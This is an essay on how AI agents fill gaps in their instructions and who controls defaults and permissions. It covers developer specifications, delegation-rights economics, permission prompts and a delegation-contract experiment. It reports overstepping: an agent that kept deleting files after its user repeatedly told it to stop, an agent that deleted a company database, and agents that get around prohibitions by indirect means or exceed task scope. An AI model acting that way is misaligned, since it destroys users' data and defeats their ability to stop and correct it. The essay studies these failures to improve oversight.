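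Yue sent several more messages telling the agent to stop, and it went on deleting, which losing the first instruction doesn't explain. She had every right to overrule the agent, but for a few minutes she had no effective way to do it. She couldn't stop it from her phone and, as Krebs on Security (2026) recounts, had to run to the computer it was working on.

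## Who sets the defaults and permissions

The user's request only partly determines how an agent fills gaps in its instructions. The developer has trained the model to favour some plans over others. An employer, or the company that sells the agent, decides which passwords and tools it gets, and the operators of outside websites decide whether to let it in. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database could do so partly because other people had issued a powerful access token and built a service that didn't ask for confirmation.

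### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) set certain "root" rules that only it could change, such as those against causing physical harm. It delegated "all remaining power" to its own system messages, to operators (companies that build products on the model) and to users, in that order. If two instructions conflict, the model should follow the one from the higher level. For example, if an operator that sells a coding tool tells the model never to publish an app, the model shouldn't give a public address to a user who asks for one, and the user may never see the operator's instruction.

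This looks like an allocation of residual control over the model, not the computer. OpenAI decides how its model should treat a request that doesn't mention ports. It can revise that decision without asking the company whose laptop the model is running commands on, although it has no say in whether that laptop may have an open port.

In the 2025 version, OpenAI wanted the user and the agent to share an understanding of which sub-goals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when it must stop to ask. In one example, a user tells the agent to book a business trip to London and to "go ahead and book everything". The agent first replies with a plan that includes a budget of $4,000 and a 24-hour deadline, neither of which the user had mentioned. The user can correct both before the agent spends any money.

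Once the user and the agent had agreed on a scope, the agent had to stay inside it, even if going outside it seemed best for the user. It also had to prefer actions it could reverse itself, and to consider making a backup before an irreversible one. For example, an agent asked to delete old promotional emails was expected to offer to archive them instead. On small matters, the agent was expected to assume the user wanted what an average reasonable person would want, and to avoid trivial questions.

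OpenAI has since revised the Model Spec, and the current version dates from October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. The basic division of power has not changed. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises that OpenAI sets the boundaries, operators direct their applications within them, and users direct the work.

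*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares this version with an earlier one and finds them similar in philosophy and practice, but some of the changes affect how the model should handle gaps in its instructions. OpenAI now tells the model not to get around a prohibition by indirect means, which should cover an agent that isn't allowed to open the firewall and builds a tunnel instead. It also tells the model not to treat a prediction of what a user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made.

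Another change may weaken users' protection. The rule about controlling side effects used to be a root rule but is now a user-level default, which an explicit instruction can override. Mowshowitz regrets this but reports Claude Opus's opinion that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already authorise. That may be right when users give the instruction, but under the 2025 rules operators could override user-level defaults too. If they still can, the maker of a coding tool could tell the model not to worry about side effects, and the people using the tool might not find out.

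A user-level default still applies when the user says nothing about it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes defaults as the model's "best guess" when nobody has stated a preference. Context alone can change the default tone of a reply, but only explicit words can change a user-level default. Sounding rushed therefore doesn't switch off the agent's caution, though typing "Change whatever you like, just get it online" probably does.

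Anthropic publishes a similar document, a constitution for its Claude models. According to ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude*, the company says it "directly shapes Claude's behavior". Anthropic wrote it mainly for Claude to read, while OpenAI wrote the Model Spec mainly for people. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue.

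When an instruction leaves something out, a rule can't help if its author never imagined the gap. Good character might help, but a user can't easily predict what a model with good character will do about a startup file. OpenAI argues for written policies partly for predictability, and adds that intelligence alone isn't enough for a model to determine which trade-offs to make.

Both documents describe how an agent is meant to behave, so a user can't be certain that it will follow the rule about side effects. Anthropic accepts that Claude may not always live up to the constitution. OpenAI usually writes the Model Spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead of its current models, and admits that training can accidentally teach the wrong thing.

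### Shadow principals

Anthropic lists itself, operators and users as the three "principals" that Claude has to consider when it tries to be helpful. Agency law usually starts from a principal who gives instructions and an agent who carries them out. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents’ Shadow Principals*, argues that the developer of an AI agent doesn't fit this picture, because developers have a "persistent, extensive, obscured, though incomplete influence" over what the agent does, even while it is supposedly acting for the user. Lee calls them shadow principals, and argues that current agency law can't deal with them adequately and that their presence undermines its goals.

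An AI developer can release a new model, and within a day thousands of users may get a different kind of result from the same instruction. A law school also shapes how its graduates interpret clients' vague instructions for decades, and nobody regards the school as a hidden client. But the school can't change all its graduates' habits overnight, and it usually has nothing to sell to their clients.

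The developer's influence can matter even without a selfish motive. In 2025 OpenAI told its models not to pursue revenue for the company, which would rule out steering users towards its own paid products. But such a rule doesn't address unintended bias. If training rewards an agent for links that work and never penalises links that stay open too long, the agent may favour permanent addresses for all users. The developer would then have some of the real authority over many firewalls without formal authority over any of them.

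Lee would adapt agency law rather than abandon it, which seems sensible because the user's right to overrule the agent is still worth having. A user can counter the bias by saying "No public address", but only if they know there is something to overrule.

### Permissions from an employer

An employer can limit what an agent does by writing an instruction, such as "Never open the firewall", and relying on the model to follow it. It can also run the agent under an account that lacks permission to open the firewall, which works whether or not the model follows instructions.

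Withholding permissions has drawbacks too. If the volunteers need a permanent address and only an administrator can create one, the employee has to wait for the administrator. The employer also has to decide in advance which permissions a task will need, despite knowing less about the task than the employee does. Employers who find this tiresome may issue tokens with broad permissions, which returns the choice to the agent.

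### When a platform refuses the agent

Some tasks take the agent beyond the user's machine, such as inviting two hundred volunteers, for which it might log in to the user's account on a messaging platform. The platform might let the user send the messages by hand but forbid software from sending them. In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) ask who should decide whether software can act for the user. They define a delegation right as an account holder's right to have software do what the holder is already allowed to do. Delegating doesn't transfer the account or expand what it can do, and the holder can withdraw the delegation at any time.

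Zhang and Xu use two disputes as stylised examples. In the dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity, a shopping agent saves its user from having to compare products but may disrupt the shop's advertising and fraud checks. In the dispute between the messaging platform WeChat and the AI assistant Doubao, the agent also reads text written by the user's friends, who never agreed to this.

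In their model, the user invests in setting up and monitoring the agent's work, the agent's provider invests in making its software work well and safely on the platform, and the platform invests in infrastructure and fraud prevention. The three parties then bargain over the gains, which the model divides by the Shapley value, as Hart and Moore did with the yacht. Control of the account affects only *v*, the value the user and the provider could achieve without the platform's cooperation. *v* is zero if the platform controls the account, because the platform can block the agent, and positive if the user controls it.

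The user's share of the gains is

(2*G* + *v* + *M* − 2*N*)/6,

where *G* is the value when all three cooperate, *M* is what the user and the platform could achieve without the agent, and *N* is what the provider and the platform could achieve without the user. For example, let *G* = 120, *M* = 60 and *N* = 30, and suppose that *v* rises to 24 under user control.

| | Platform control | User control |
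|---|---|---|
| User's share | 40 | 44 |
| Provider's share | 25 | 29 |
| Platform's share | 55 | 47 |

The user and the provider each gain a sixth of *v*, and the platform loses a third. Platform control therefore creates a hold-up problem. The user and the provider expect the platform to take more of what they build, so they build less.

User control reduces that problem, but the provider may still spend too little on security because it receives only a third of any increase in *G*, including increases from making the agent safer. If an extra dollar spent on security would prevent two dollars of harm, the provider would get back only about 67 cents.

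This second distortion also arises under platform control, where the provider again receives a third of *G*. In the model's formula for risk, only the provider's investment makes accidents less costly. In the basic simulation, the expected cost of accidents is slightly lower under user control (0.041) than under platform control (0.043), because the provider invests a little more. When Zhang and Xu map the conditions that favour each regime, they raise the baseline risk and assume that only 15% of the provider's investment goes into security under user control. Platform control then does better at 46% of the points on the map. The basic model gives little support to the argument that a platform's veto protects people's private messages, though it may well do so.

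Their preferred arrangement is certified delegation. An agent that meets a published risk standard gets protected access, and the platform may still refuse one that doesn't. Because only agents that meet the standard are protected, providers have a reason to invest enough to meet it. If the standard is too lenient, the arrangement works much like user control. If it is too strict, providers won't bother to qualify, and the platform keeps its veto.

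In the simulation, the provider invests 1.01 under platform control, 1.08 under user control and 1.96 under certification. The economic loss, compared with ideal investment by everyone, is 19.5%, 17.5% and 9.5% respectively. Zhang and Xu chose the parameters to illustrate the mechanism and warn against reading the results as estimates of any real dispute. The exact percentages deserve little weight even as illustrations, because applying the paper's stated formulas to the investments it reports gives losses of about 21%, 19% and 12%. The ranking of the three arrangements stays the same.

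The best standard in the simulation requires more investment than the provider would make for access alone, so the regime might need subsidies or lower fees to work. Someone must also run the certification. The platform knows its own systems best but could use safety as a pretext for excluding a competitor, while a government agency might be too slow. Zhang and Xu see advantages in independent auditors under public oversight, particularly when the platform sells a rival agent.

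They would also certify agents for particular tasks, so that an agent allowed to compare products isn't automatically allowed to buy them. Certification would help a user judge whether an agent respects limits in general, but it wouldn't give the agent details specific to that user, such as whether the user's volunteers need access after Friday.

### How a user can keep the choice

Lu and colleagues propose four design principles that would leave less to companies and let users keep more control over how an agent turns a goal into a plan, though each principle has a drawback.

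One option is for users to state boundaries separately from the goal. On a short form, they could specify whether changes may persist, whether anything may be reachable from the internet, which files are in scope and when the agent must ask them. If the form takes two minutes, a user who starts ten tasks a day will spend twenty minutes a day on it. Filling in a saved profile takes two minutes once, but the profile will fit some tasks badly. Users can also learn from the form, as they can from an agent's questions, about options they had never heard of.

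Whoever designs the form still has a good deal of power, because they choose the questions and which boxes start out ticked, and many users will leave the boxes as they are. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes something similar for the company's always-on agents, called dots. It says that users can set Custom Rules for what a dot may do on its own, and that there is a separate check before the dot acts.

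The second principle is to have the user confirm risky steps before the agent takes them. This catches choices that the form didn't anticipate, but it interrupts the user each time and is less effective when the user gives the requests less attention.

Third, the system should keep a record of the plan. Lu and colleagues think a list of commands is not enough. They would also keep the agent's breakdown of the goal, the risky steps it considered and its reason for choosing one route over the others. Such a record takes time to read and may contain secrets, and the agent's stated reason may be wrong. The record may also be read too late to prevent harm. If the agent opens a port on Friday and nobody reads the record until Monday, strangers could have used the port all weekend. The record is probably most useful for improving the boundaries for next time.

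The last option is to confine the workspace, for example by running the agent in a container that separates its files and programs from the rest of the machine. This protects users even if they didn't say how to do the task and the agent chose badly. But confinement is rarely complete. When Lu and colleagues ran OpenClaw in a container, it could still write to folders on the host machine, and some of its network ports were open to the outside.

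Some tasks also can't be done in a fully isolated container. If nobody outside the container can reach the app, the agent hasn't shared it with the collaborators. The user has to allow outside access, and somebody then has to decide how much to allow and when to end it.

Lu and colleagues suggest that developers start with a few high-impact actions, such as exposing something to the internet, and add boundary profiles and fuller records later. This would limit interruptions at first, but the developer would again choose which actions to include.

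### What approval is worth

Anthropic has reported that users approve 93% of permission prompts. This could mean that agents mostly ask to do sensible things or that users mostly don't read the prompts.

Suppose agents make 1,000 requests, 20 of them dangerous. Careful users refuse those 20 and another 50 that they merely dislike. Careless users refuse 70 at random, so on average they approve 18.6 of the dangerous ones. Both groups approve 93% of requests, but the careless users get little protection.

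The approval rate for dangerous requests alone would be a more useful figure. Researchers could measure it in a test environment by mixing in a few requests that any careful reader should refuse. If users approved 93% of those as well, the prompts would provide almost no protection.

Answering prompts may be a poor use of time even when the answers are honest. If each prompt takes ten seconds, 100 prompts take almost 17 minutes and produce seven refusals, or about 2.4 minutes per refusal. That time is well spent if the refusals prevent leaks and lost databases, but not if they mostly prevent an unwanted folder name.

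In 2025, OpenAI warned that asking users to confirm trivial actions could habituate them to approving everything. If so, an extra prompt takes up the user's time and also makes the next prompt less effective. After an agent has asked forty times about installing packages, the user is less likely to read its question about the firewall carefully.

The wording of a permission prompt also matters. A prompt that asks "Bind to 0.0.0.0 and allow port 8080?" would let everyone who can reach the machine try to open the app, but many users wouldn't know that. Users who approve it without understanding it have given only weak consent, although the provider may cite their approval after a leak. The prompt could instead ask, "Anyone on the internet will be able to open this app until you turn it off. Allow this?" This takes about as long to read, and approving it is much more meaningful consent because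 it tells users what they are allowing.

### Written delegation contracts

A user can also specify what the agent must report. In *Software Delegation Contracts*, Schmalbach (2026) tested whether a written contract improves the work of coding agents or makes it easier to review. The contract stated the objective, what the agent should leave alone, which files and commands it could use, and what evidence it had to return. Schmalbach compared it with an ordinary request of the kind a competent colleague might write.

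The ten tasks, such as fixing a bug in a login check or correcting out-of-date instructions, came from a program of about 600 lines. Two Claude models, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, made 64 runs in total. Hidden tests checked the work, and three AI reviewers scored each result without knowing which instructions the agent had received.

| | Ordinary request | Written contract |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the hidden tests | 100% | 100% |
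| Listed changed files with reasons | 7% | 93% |
| Stated known limitations | 0% | 80% |
| Reviewers' score for evidence (out of 5) | 3.90 | 4.73 |
| Tokens (units of text) per run | 20,087 | 22,690 |
| Seconds per run | 32.7 | 45.2 |

The contracts increased token use by 13% and time by 38%, but the score for evidence rose in 22 of 30 matched pairs and fell in none. The contracts couldn't improve correctness, because every run had already passed, or reduce how often agents touched files outside their tasks, because no agent in either group did so.

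The agents evidently supplied what the contract required and little more. None listed the remaining risks under the ordinary request or the basic contract. When Schmalbach required a section on those risks in four further runs, all four reports included one. An agent that can describe the risks of its work may therefore not mention them until asked, so operators have good reason to ask by default.

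The jump from 7% to 93% mostly shows that agents follow a request for a list. The experiment couldn't test whether the list helps a person catch bad work, because there was no bad work to catch. The reviewers were also models from the same family as the agents. A human reviewer might be less pleased that the average report more than doubled in length, from 769 to 1,661 characters. Schmalbach didn't measure reviewing time, which would matter much more to most users than the extra 12.5 seconds the agent took.

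The results also don't show that written limits are unnecessary. The ordinary requests were deliberately written well, with natural hints about scope, and the tasks gave the agent little reason to exceed that scope. In Huang and colleagues' tests, where some tasks tempted the agent to overstep, compliance fell sharply without written constraints. A fair trial of delegation contracts would need tasks like these, such as a deployment that works only if the agent fixes a difficult fault or switches off a login page.

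The weaker model, Haiku, gained more from the contracts than Sonnet did, apparently because Sonnet already wrote better reports unprompted. But a user can find out which files changed without relying on either model, as Schmalbach's scoring software did for every run by comparing the files before and after. The agent only has to explain why it changed them.
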